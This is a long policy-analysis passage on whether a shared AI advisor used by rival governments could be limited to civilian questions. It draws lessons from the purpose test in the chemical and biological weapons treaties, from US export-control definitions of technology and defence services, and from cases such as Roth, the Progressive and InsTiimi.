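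## Purpose as the test in the chemical and biological weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 rest on the same idea as the 1932 committee's finding that a substance becomes a weapon only through its use. They ban germs, toxins and toxic chemicals according to their intended use rather than by a list, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. These treaties would be the obvious model if reviewers at the shared advisor had to judge why a government was asking a question.

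### Two definitions

Article I of the biological treaty, which NTI reproduces, bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". ("Prophylactic" means preventing disease, as a vaccine does.) The article's second paragraph bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

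The chemical treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes and carries out, has a more elaborate definition. Under Article II.1, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only while "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A chemical is toxic if its chemical action can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

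An owner therefore needs a permitted purpose and may keep only an amount consistent with it. A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine meets both conditions. If it kept enough for fifty years, it would probably fail the condition on quantity, even if the manager swore that he only wanted clean water.

Article II.9 permits four kinds of purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; law enforcement, including riot control; and military purposes that are unconnected with chemical weapons and do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare. The fourth kind allows an army to fuel its rockets with a poisonous liquid, for instance, because the army uses the liquid for propulsion.

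The chemical treaty separates poisoning from everything else that armies do with chemicals, much as the NPT separates nuclear explosives from submarine engines. Members who wanted a civilian-only rule could judge purpose as the treaty does, but they would have to draw a line between civilian and military activity, which the treaty does not do.

### Why the drafters avoided a list

*Memorandum submitted by Professor J P Perry Robinson, University of Sussex*, evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2000, gives two main reasons why the negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty made purpose the test. Many chemicals are as useful in peace as in war, so governments could ban only certain uses of them. Science would also produce new poisons that nobody had listed. In Perry Robinson's view, the treaty bans particular purposes rather than chemical weapons themselves, and its drafters copied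 this approach from the biological weapons treaty.

The worry about new poisons proved justified in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, one of a group developed by Soviet chemists, against a former Russian spy. No Novichok agent was on the treaty's lists, but Article II already made one a chemical weapon if its holder meant to poison people with it. Members added Novichok agents to the lists only in 2019.

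Lists can miss familiar substances too. Pearson argues in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion* that Iraq under Saddam Hussein wanted chemicals to use at a time of its own choosing. It did not need agents that would last for years in storage, so more readily available chemicals would have been enough.

Both reasons apply even more strongly to the shared advisor. People would consult a superhuman expert largely to learn things nobody knows yet, and members could hardly list inventions that the advisor had not yet described.

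### How the chemical treaty makes purpose checkable

Inspectors cannot observe an owner's intent, but they can check whether the size of a stockpile fits its stated purpose. A few grams of nerve agent are consistent with testing gas masks, while fifty tonnes are far too much for that use.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what governments must report and where inspectors go. They do not define what a chemical weapon is. Schedule 1 contains chemicals developed or used primarily as weapons that have little or no peaceful use, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The reporting rules also cover unlisted chemicals if a factory makes enough of them, and Pearson gives the thresholds.

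| Chemicals | Main limits and duties |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | At most 1 tonne per country, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes only |
| Schedule 2: some civilian use, but not on a large scale | Declarations and inspections above amounts that vary by chemical |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Declarations from sites that make more than 30 tonnes a year |
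| Unlisted organic chemicals | Declarations from sites that make more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Inspectors visit declared sites to check that the declarations are true. A member that suspects a violation elsewhere can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested one.

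Most of these checks require little judgment of purpose. An inspector at a pesticide plant compares tonnages with a declaration, much as an IAEA inspector does with plutonium. Governments are mainly responsible for preventing the misuse of any toxic chemical, listed or not, on their own territory. Perry Robinson pointed out in 2000 that the OPCW's staff were watching only 29 chemicals and 14 families of chemicals. He thought no other country matched Britain's efforts to cover the rest, yet the British report for 1998 did not expressly mention the criterion. According to Pearson, the report for 2003 had a whole section on it.

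OPCW's scientific advisers accepted this gap in a 2003 report, quoted by Pearson, where they called some risk "unavoidable in order to keep verification acceptable, feasible, and affordable". If a shared advisor were run the same way, its reviewers would look closely at a few listed subjects and trust each government with everything else. Rivals might accept that for unlisted solvents, but they would be much less likely to accept it if the unlisted subjects included most of engineering.

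### The same criterion without inspectors

The biological treaty has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. Members can consult one another under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Perry Robinson recalls that in the early 1970s governments did not agree that an international verification system would be worth its cost. In 1997 Cuba used Article V to accuse the United States of infesting Cuban crops with insects called thrips. The consultation reached no definite conclusion, although Cuba declared itself satisfied.

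In two larger and worse cases, the Soviet Union built entire cities for developing germ weapons, and Iraq began a crash programme in the late 1980s. Both governments insisted that their work was defensive (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*). Without checks, the one agreement in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone did not prevent either programme.

Quantity would have been a poorer guide for inspectors in biology than in chemistry anyway, because germs, unlike nerve agents, multiply. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample that it had good reason to keep.

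Talks on a protocol to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected both the draft and the format of the negotiations (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002, *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). In 2022 members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. The group did not finish on time in December 2025, according to Guthrie's (2025) daily reports from the meetings.

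*The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the group had agreed at least provisionally on 93.5% of its draft report by the end of its ninth session, on 21 August 2026. It also describes a compromise on verification that borrows wording from Article I. But the compromise concerns what future discussions of verification might cover, so even complete success would not create an inspectorate. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (NTI, 2026) describes transfers as deeply contested, because some states want easier access to biological materials and expertise while others want to keep their right to refuse it.

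UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the next session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last five working days of the group's mandate. Italy's ambassador warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

### A germ bomb built for defence

In September 2001 Miller and colleagues revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet-designed germ bomb, without a fuse and with harmless substitutes for the germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts and run it on harmless substitutes. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

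The officials who argued about these projects agreed on what the agencies had built, and the reports quote none who thought the United States was preparing a germ attack. They disagreed about how much the treaty allowed for a protective purpose. CIA lawyers considered the bomb model lawful because the intent was defensive. One official said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," and another, at the State Department, held that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

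Article I mentions protective purposes in its paragraph on germs but not in its paragraph on weapons, which favours the State Department. However, the weapons paragraph covers only devices designed for hostile purposes or armed conflict, so the CIA could reply that it had designed its copy to take measurements.

Former American arms control officials were also divided. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told Miller and colleagues that the research as described to him was "foolish, but not illegal". Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the government's arms control agency, called the administration's reading a "gross misrepresentation". A European official told Brugger that Washington would have been the first to accuse another country that had done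 the same work.

That remark fits an older finding by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg. In FAS's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, he recalls his 1970 study of whether anyone could tell offensive from defensive research. He thought it was perhaps possible, but that people's judgement of a single experiment depended largely on what they already knew or suspected about the country's programme as a whole. Leitenberg admits that this is circular, since observers would normally look at the experiments to learn the programme's purpose.

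An early British draft would have banned research aimed at producing germ weapons, but the American and Soviet diplomats who wrote the final text made the problem harder by leaving out the word "research". An American policy memorandum of November 1969 limited the country's own programme to defensive purposes but allowed research into offensive aspects where this was necessary to work out defences. A government that allows itself this exception has little ground for denouncing the same research in other countries.

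The secrecy of such projects also did damage. Administration officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep them secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol, but the Pentagon's spokeswoman denied any connection. Leonard thought openness was evidence of good intent.

This dispute would affect how the shared advisor handles the sample question about a vaccine, which looks like the most innocent of the eight. To protect people from a new family of viruses, scientists have to understand how those viruses cause harm. A government planning to use a virus as a weapon would also want to vaccinate its own troops first.

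### Knockout gas for the police

In October 2002 Russian security forces pumped an incapacitating drug into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding about 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drug. The chemical treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement.

Nineteen years later, the treaty's members adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Under this decision, releasing such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement, so nobody can justify it as law enforcement. Switzerland (2022) said that consensus seemed impossible and asked for a roll-call vote. The vote was 85 to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

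Both sides accepted that police may use some chemicals and that drugs of this type have legitimate uses, which the decision does not restrict. The majority relied on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that the margin between a disabling dose and a deadly one can be very small, because an aerosol spreads unevenly and people react differently. The United States added that governments might develop a military capability under the guise of police work. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's envoy, said the decision contradicted the treaty and failed to specify the chemicals. He told TASS that there were about 10,000 of them, with uses in farming, pharmaceuticals and elsewhere.

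The 85 governments in the majority excluded one method of delivering one class of chemicals, rather than trying to judge what a particular police force intended. An outsider can observe both the method and the chemical. Shulgin objected to where the category's boundaries lay, which is a more manageable dispute than one about motives.

Members of a shared advisor would probably end up doing the same with one disputed class of questions after another, and they would need a voting rule that the losing side respected. The ten governments that lost the 2021 vote were still bound by a treaty they had already joined, but a member that lost an important vote over the advisor might leave.

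### Tear gas at the front

Police may use tear gas on rioters, but Article I.5 of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from using it "as a method of warfare". The chemical and the grenade can be identical in both cases, so the quantity doesn't distinguish the permitted use from the banned one.

Governments that agree on every fact of an incident can still disagree about whether it involved a "method of warfare". In a 1975 executive order, the United States reserved the right to use tear gas in war for defensive purposes that save lives, such as rescuing the crew of a crashed aircraft or stopping attackers who shelter behind civilians. On this view, using tear gas in a rescue is not a method of warfare, even on a battlefield. Britain, among others, has taken the stricter view that using tear gas against enemy soldiers is a method of warfare even if the aim is to save lives.

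The war in Ukraine has produced a different kind of dispute, mainly over who used tear gas. OPCW (2025) confirmed for the second time that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas, and a third confirmation followed in June 2025. OPCW did not say who had used the gas, and Russia and Ukraine accuse each other, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported. It would be hard to claim that a gas grenade in a trench was meant for riot control, because the location is strong evidence of purpose. A question sent to the shared advisor lacks such evidence, because the sender can choose where it appears to come from.

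### Purpose when the thing is a question

The members could adopt the criterion and allow any question with a civilian purpose. The argument against this rule starts from the premise that purpose belongs to the asker. The question "How can engineers make a submarine's pump quieter?" could come from someone who studies whales or someone who hunts ships, and its wording doesn't reveal which. A tank of chlorine doesn't reveal its owner's purpose either, yet chlorine is successfully regulated by purpose under the chemical weapons treaty.

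The next premise is that one answer can serve many purposes at once, whereas a tonne of chlorine used to treat water cannot also fill a chemical shell. A reviewer who correctly identified the asker's purpose would therefore know only one of the answer's uses.

Finally, the purpose can change after the asker has read the answer. The chemical treaty covers such changes because its duties are permanent. If a factory buys a chemical for pesticide and the government later decides to use it as a poison, the stock becomes a chemical weapon that day and the government must destroy it. But nobody can destroy an answer that officials have understood. The change need not involve bad faith. A transport ministry might ask how to make ferry pumps quieter for passengers, notice from the answer that the method would also work in a submarine, and then tell the navy. A review of the question could not have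 detected a military purpose, because the ministry did not have one yet.

If all three premises hold, a rule that looked only at purpose would fail the test of sufficiency, because reviewers could judge every asker's purpose perfectly and still pass answers that end up being used in warships. Judging purpose would still have some value, since it would stop openly military requests and force a dishonest government to invent a civilian project and keep the story consistent for years.

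A defender of the criterion could reply that inspectors under these treaties also have to infer purpose, using quantity and context as evidence. Leitenberg describes a 1993 American list of 40 characteristics, from funding to waste treatment, which seemed to separate germ weapons plants from commercial ones reasonably well. A Russian list from the same year included troops training to use germ weapons, and vaccine stocks larger than a country needs in peacetime.

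Excess detail in a question is the closest equivalent to excess tonnage. Members could allow a question only if its stated civilian purpose justifies its subject and level of detail. An oceanographer who records whales from a research ship has good reason to want a quiet pump, but no reason to ask for one that still works 400 metres down or survives a nearby explosion. A reviewer could strike out those requirements without deciding whether she was lying.

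The asker's circumstances would also count. A fisheries ministry with three research ships and a budget for refitting them is more believable than one with no ships. The members could also ask the ministry a year later what it had done with the answer, and refuse its next question if it could not show that it had used the answer. A patient government could get around this check by actually refitting the ships.

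This kind of evidence can reveal a bad purpose more easily than it can prove a good one. No innocent purpose explains fifty tonnes of nerve agent, but someone who holds only a few grams might still intend harm. The chemical treaty can work despite that uncertainty because a few grams are not enough to supply an army. By contrast, the answer to a short question about a pump for a real research ship, with no suspicious detail, might contain an idea that makes a whole fleet quieter. The navy's own engineers could work out how to handle depth and explosions.

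## Export controls on knowledge and advice

An engineer who emails a foreign customer instructions for making a turbine blade may need a government licence, even if she never ships a blade. Export officials can often start by asking what the instructions would let somebody make, which is easier to establish than why the customer wants them. Export control is the closest existing legal practice to sorting the shared advisor's answers into civilian and military.

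American law has two main sets of export control rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most other goods and are strictest about the dual-use items on the Commerce Control List.

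### From a listed item to the knowledge behind it

Both sets of rules list controlled items and extend the controls to information about them. BIS defines "technology" as "information necessary for" developing, producing or using an item, in any form from a blueprint to a conversation. That definition would cover most of engineering, so the Commerce list generally controls only "required" technology, the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

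BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A factory using methods A, B and C can reach only 399 MHz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, although the factory uses all five. An exporter can apply this test without judging the customer's motives, as long as she knows the threshold and which methods bring the product up to it.

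The sample question about a turbine alloy shows how the test might work for the advisor. One entry on the Commerce list covers technology required for single-crystal turbine blades that last more than 400 hours at 1,000 °C under a stress of 200 megapascals. A reviewer with test data could check an answer against those figures. But the entry applies to blades for airliners as well as fighters, so it doesn't separate civilian engines from military ones. An answer to the sample question would also have to describe an alloy better than present ones, and good present alloys already exceed the threshold. A rule based on that threshold would therefore block the advisor's most valuable answers on alloys, while allowing those that an engineer could find in a textbook.

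Some entries set no numerical threshold. One covers aircraft "specially designed" for military use, and BIS explains that any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft is controlled "regardless of significance". Without a threshold, the reviewer has to decide what is military.

The test for "specially designed" has two steps. An item first meets the definition if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, or if it is a part for use in or with a listed item. It is then excluded if any of six exceptions applies. Bolts, washers and springs are always excluded. So is a part that matches one already in production for an unlisted product, or one that its developers intended from the start for both listed and unlisted products. If an exception depends on what the developers intended, documents from the time must prove it.

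BIS illustrates the first step with a garage door opener. Somebody could use one to set off an explosive charge, but its short range and simple coding mean it isn't specially designed for that.

Under this test, a quiet pump already in production for ferries would probably not be controlled, even if a navy bought the same pump for its submarines, but a pump developed only for submarines would be. The test gives a more definite answer than either reading of "peaceful", but the answer depends on the pump's history, and a government willing to wait could avoid control by fitting the pump to a ferry first.

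Missile-related entries often use the much broader phrase "capable of", which covers items even if nobody designed or modified them for the purpose. BIS notes that any memory circuit built to military specifications would be "capable of" operating in a guidance system. Using that phrase in the advisor's rule would come close to banning help with "any military purpose" again.

### When telling someone counts as exporting

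BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines releasing technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Texas who explains a controlled process to a Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil.

If reviewers from five countries read the advisor's reply about turbine alloys to decide whether to release it, then by the logic of deemed exports the reply has already reached all five countries. The members could let reviewers see only the question, but they may not be able to tell from the question how useful the answer will be.

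The ITAR equivalent of controlled technology is "technical data". *§ 120.33 Technical data*, in the US government's online legal code (eCFR), defines it mainly as information "required for" activities from design to modification of defence articles, meaning items on the Munitions List. The definition excludes principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities" and information in the public domain.

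Whether information is already public can decide a criminal case. Chi Mak, an engineer in California, was convicted of trying to send China documents that included work on a quiet electric drive for warships. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Mak* (2012) and noted that the jury instructions had required prosecutors to prove that the documents were not in the public domain. An agreement about the advisor would also need to assign this burden of proof to someone.

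American law also controls military help to foreigners. eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines a "defense service" to include "the furnishing of assistance (including training)" to foreign persons in work on defence articles, from design to destruction. The term also covers military training of foreign forces by any means, including exercises, correspondence courses and "military advice".

The definition of a defence service has no exemption for help that draws only on public information. A retired officer who used only library books to teach a foreign army to plan a retreat could need a licence, even though anyone may export the books. Much of the advisor's work would also apply known facts to one government's problem, so an answer might be a defence service even if it contained no technical data.

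In July 2024 the State Department (2024) proposed spelling out controls on help that involves no weapon. It reasoned that some intelligence and military assistance gives foreigners "a critical military or intelligence advantage". The draft covered planning, leading or evaluating military operations, including their logistics. A plan to supply 50,000 people after an earthquake would come close to planning military logistics if the people were soldiers. The draft used a method the department called "catch and release", in which a broad description covers many activities and specific exceptions then exempt some of them. The draft had not replaced the older definition by June 2026.

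The phrase "critical advantage" would let trivial military questions through, which makes it attractive to the advisor's members. But a reviewer would have to estimate how much an answer helps, as well as whether it is military, and rivals would disagree even more about how much it helps.

### Published information and fundamental research

These controls exclude large parts of science. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is generally not subject to the Commerce rules once it is publicly available without restrictions on sharing it, whether in a library, at an open conference or on the internet. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists further exclusions, including material taught in university catalogue courses and information in open patents.

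The exclusion for published material does not cover some encryption software or certain gun files posted online. The gun files stay controlled if they are ready to load into a machine that can produce a firearm or its frame. An article explaining how the same parts work could still be exempt. The gun-file exception thus depends on how much work is left for the reader. The same test may be useful for the advisor, whose answers could range from a general principle to a finished production file.

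A separate exclusion covers results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for "proprietary or national security reasons". If a sponsor can forbid publication, the exclusion generally does not apply until that restriction ends. Two laboratories could therefore obtain the same result about heat-resistant alloys, and only the one that kept it secret might need an export licence.

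The policy behind this dates from the Cold War. Physics Today reported that in the early 1980s American officials used export rules and a nuclear secrecy law to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. A 1982 study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open science had contributed little. President Reagan responded with directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It stated that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and that the government should classify federally funded research when national security required controlling it.

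The directive let agencies review research periodically for possible classification, which Physics Today called a loophole. The Pentagon reaffirmed the policy in 2008 after complaints about restrictions that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

Published science can still be useful to armies despite these exclusions. Corson's finding was about leaks in 1982, when foreign engineers still had to turn a journal article into a weapon. A shared advisor could do much of that work for them. Its members might still want to leave basic science unrestricted, since they would lose a great deal under a ban, but the 1982 evidence on leaks would be a poor reason to think it safe.

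### Item, use, user or country

Export rules draw lines in four main ways, and officials often combine them.

| Line drawn by | What an official has to know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | Whether the item or information fits an entry | New inventions and useful things nobody listed |
| End use | What the recipient will do with it | Lies and later changes of plan |
| End user | Who will receive it | Front companies and civilian firms that later help an army |
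| Country | Where the recipient is based | Military use in permitted countries |

A country test also blocks harmless use in a barred country. It would not help among the advisor's members, since rivals have already agreed to admit one another.

In November 2026, BIS introduced a rule that shows how far officials will go to avoid judging use. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet. A Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a data centre elsewhere. BIS (2026) announced that it was closing this route.

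The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work as a linked whole count together, and the rule also covers chips whose owner later switches to such customers.

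An official can apply this rule without knowing what anyone computes. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H200s to design cancer drugs exceeds the threshold, while one that rents eight to make a submarine's pump quieter reaches about 1% of the threshold, although other controls on military use might still apply. Like the limits on computing time considered earlier, the threshold can restrict large projects but doesn't distinguish valuable answers from harmless ones.

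BIS had combined the tests differently in January 2026, when it eased its licensing policy for H200-class chips going to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exporter had to confirm, among other conditions, that the chips would not go to restricted military uses or users, and describe how the buyer would keep such users from gaining remote access. An American exporter can make those promises about a Chinese buyer but has limited means of checking them years later.

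### A drone, a bomb and a turntable

Three court cases show different ways of finding the boundary when people dispute it.

John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on a US Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to control airflow over a wing. He gave a Chinese graduate student access to project data and took restricted material to China. A court sentenced him to four years in prison (Justice Department, *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*).

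In *US v. Roth* (2011), Roth argued on appeal that ITAR did not control the data because the project's next phase involved tests on commercial aircraft, according to the Export Law Blog. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument. It held that the Munitions List covered the data and equipment because the project's "final objective" was to put the actuators on military drones, even though the next test would have looked civilian.

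The court also held that, to be convicted, Roth had to know his conduct was unlawful, but not that the item was on the list. Burns (2011), an export lawyer, noted that four other appeal courts took the same view, although another had appeared to require knowledge of the list. A reader commented under his post that exporters were more at risk than ever of officials second-guessing them after the event. In Roth's case, a military contract at least documented the final objective. A ministry asking the advisor a question would write its own description of the project and might leave out the last phase.

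The 1979 *Progressive* case was about the information itself. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from unclassified sources, interviews and factory tours, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government asked a federal court to block publication under the Atomic Energy Act. The act's category of "restricted data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have removed it from the category. Under the "born secret" doctrine, such information is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person derives it without seeing a secret document.

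Government lawyers argued that facts from public sources could become restricted when combined. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but found that it contained vital concepts that were not public and could help a country build the bomb sooner. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" doctrine was constitutional, so the case is weak authority for it.

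The doctrine would fit an AI advisor better than it fitted Morland. The advisor's answer exists inside the machine before any person has read it, so the members could withhold it without taking it away from a human author. They would still need a short and definite list of subjects, like the one in the Atomic Energy Act, because applying the doctrine to anything with military value could mean withholding most of engineering.

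The European Union's Court of Justice took another approach in *InsTiimi* (C-615/10), a 2012 judgment about public purchasing. The Finnish armed forces had bought a tiltable turntable to hold objects during electromagnetic measurements, for use in simulating and practising electronic warfare. They did not hold the open competition that EU law normally requires, relying on an exemption for military equipment. InsTiimi, a company that had lost the contract, objected that the turntable came from civilian technology and had very similar civilian uses.

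The Court held that the army's intention was not enough. Equipment with largely identical civilian uses is exempt only if its own characteristics show that it was specially designed and developed, or substantially modified, for military purposes. The Court left the Finnish judges to decide whether this turntable qualified.

That approach is easier for rivals to check, because they can examine the object without having to know anyone's intentions. For the advisor, a question about a pump would count as military if the question or answer included features that only a warship needs, such as resistance to nearby explosions. A navy could still use any answer without such features. *InsTiimi* stopped an army from calling ordinary equipment military to escape a duty. A member of the advisor would want to do the reverse and call military equipment ordinary, which the judges did not need to worry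 about.

### Answers that no person wrote

Official measures on AI in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned what people need to build or run a model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry for weights. BIS also warned in a separate policy statement in May 2025 that exporters may need a licence if they know their chips will be used to train AI models for certain military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction purposes in countries such as China. None of these measures distinguishes a model's military answers from its civilian ones.

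The general definitions probably cover many of those answers anyway. BIS defines technology by what the information is necessary for and doesn't mention who or what produced it. Wiley Rein also describes a series of BIS opinions that foreigners' remote use of software involved no export as long as the users could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or "controlled technology". On the natural reading, a foreign user who receives a controlled blade-making process from a chatbot has received an export, just as if an engineer had typed it.

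It is less clear when an AI's answer counts as published. Suppose a model combines forty open papers into a production method that appears in none of them. The exclusion covers information that somebody has made available to the public, and nobody has made this method available. But a lawyer could argue that the model only explained public material, as a teacher would. The government's argument in the *Progressive* case supports the opposite conclusion, but the case ended before a higher court could rule on it.

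A separate AI program might also help with the reviewers' own problem. Members could have it check each draft answer against the list and release only what passes, instead of showing the draft to officials from every member state. For an entry such as 400 hours at 1,000 °C, rivals could test the program on thousands of invented answers whose correct verdicts they already knew. Testing it on "military advice" would be much harder, because they would first have to agree on the correct verdicts.

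### How much decades of licensing prove

Supporters of a civilian-only rule can point out that export officials decide tens of thousands of licence applications a year without a philosophical definition of "military". Exporters classify many more products themselves, and companies that are unsure can ask for an official classification before they ship. Courts can also enforce the controls, as they did in Roth's case. This is good evidence that trained people can apply a detailed list to a technical question before anything leaves the country.

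However, the list needs constant revision. In June 2016 BIS issued a rule that redefined even basic terms such as "technology", "required" and "published", partly to match ITAR (BIS, 2016). The AI chip rules have changed faster. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved H200-class chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In May BIS (2026) issued guidance on companies headquartered in China. In November it extended the controls to rented computing power and added licence requirements for five more countries, including Brazil and Singapore.

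A control list has to be revised regularly to stay useful. BIS can revise an American list without asking China, but the members of a shared advisor would have to agree on each new entry, and each could work out whose army it would hurt.

Even friendly governments disagree about export controls. According to Morrison Foerster, American partners and allies, as well as industry, protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states coordinate lists of arms and dual-use goods, is a closer parallel to the advisor because Russia is a member and decisions need consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, disagreement has held up many additions to those lists. The United States and several allies responded by adopting some controls on their own, including on quantum computers. They could do that because each state runs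 its own export licensing, whereas the members of a shared advisor would be setting rules for a single machine.

Licensing officers also consider who will receive an item, so they often approve weapons for allied armies and refuse civilian goods to a hostile country. Their long record shows that a government can decide what a particular foreigner may have, which is much easier than getting rivals to agree on what counts as military.

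The members could still borrow the technique for a limited purpose. A list of measurable thresholds for submarine quieting or missile guidance would give reviewers a definite standard to apply, which rivals could check. It would pass the tests of clear meaning and applicability better than the word "military" does. But it would not be sufficient, because a government could follow the advisor's tax reform and buy more warships with the added revenue without asking about a listed item.

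## Whether economic, scientific and diplomatic advice becomes military power

Opponents of a civilian-only rule can turn the case of the tax reform that pays for warships into a general argument:

1. Good civilian advice makes a country richer, more knowledgeable or more successful in negotiations.
2. A government can convert those gains into military strength.
3. Some members will gain more than others.
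4. So a rule that bars only military questions does not prevent military advantage.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the rule has to show either that a premise is false or that the rule is worth having even though it is insufficient.

### A third more to spend

Suppose two members each have an economy of 1,000 and spend 3% of it on defence, so each starts with a military budget of 30. One follows the advisor's suggestions on taxes, ports and schools and grows by 5% a year. The other asks less, or ignores what it hears, and grows by 2%. After ten years their military budgets are:

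1,000 × 1.05¹⁰ × 0.03 ≈ 48.9

1,000 × 1.02¹⁰ × 0.03 ≈ 36.6

The first budget is now a third larger than the second, although neither government has asked a military question or changed the share it spends on defence. If both economies had grown by 5%, both budgets would be 48.9, though both members would have pulled ahead of slower-growing countries outside the arrangement.

These assumptions favor the objection. Three extra percentage points of growth every year for a decade is a lot to credit to advice. A tax reform usually raises income once and doesn't keep raising the growth rate, so the first member would need a long run of good answers. It would also have to act on them, and most finance ministries already know of some tax that economists recommend and voters oppose. The first member might also have grown by 4% a year without the advisor, which would have given it a budget of 44.4.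 In that case the advisor accounts for only 4.5 of the final gap of 12.3.

The two armed forces also differ less than their annual budgets do, because ships and trained crews build up over many years. Over the whole decade the first country spends about 396 on defence and the second about 335, a difference of 18%.

The first premise survives all this. If the advisor never made anybody richer or better informed, there would be little reason to share it.

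### Marble for a tyrant

The second premise is much older than AI. Navies at war used to stop neutral merchant ships on their way to the enemy, and lawyers had to work out which cargoes the navies could take. In *De Jure Belli ac Pacis Libri Tres*, first published in 1625, the Dutch jurist Grotius (trans. 1925) divided goods into three classes. Weapons are useful only in war, and anyone who supplies them to the enemy has joined the enemy's side. Luxuries are of no use in war, so a belligerent cannot complain about them. The third class is useful in both war and peace, and includes money, provisions, ships and naval equipment.

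Grotius had no fixed answer for this last class. A belligerent who could not otherwise protect himself could intercept such goods, but would normally have to make restitution. A merchant who knowingly supplied a besieged town that was about to surrender was liable for the harm. Grotius recalls that Demetrius, while trying to starve Athens into surrender, hanged the master and pilot of a ship that tried to bring in grain, an ordinary cargo in peacetime.

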